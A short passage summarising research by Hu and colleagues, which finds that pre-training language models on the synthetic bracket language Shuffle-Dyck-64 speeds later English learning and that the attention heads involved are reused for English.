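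The bracket rules contributed to the benefit. Hu and colleagues generated strings with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples as Shuffle-Dyck-64, but without its rules. All of these helped less than Shuffle-Dyck-64 itself. A larger model, with a billion parameters, needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same English loss when it was first trained on Shuffle-Dyck-64.

The models also seem to reuse what they learned from brackets. After the bracket training, Hu and colleagues identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for Shuffle-Dyck-64. They then trained the whole model on English and switched off the other half. The remaining heads predicted English better than random halves did, and much better than the half that was switched off. But the remaining heads did not match the full model, and they lost more accuracy on word forms than on sentence structure.
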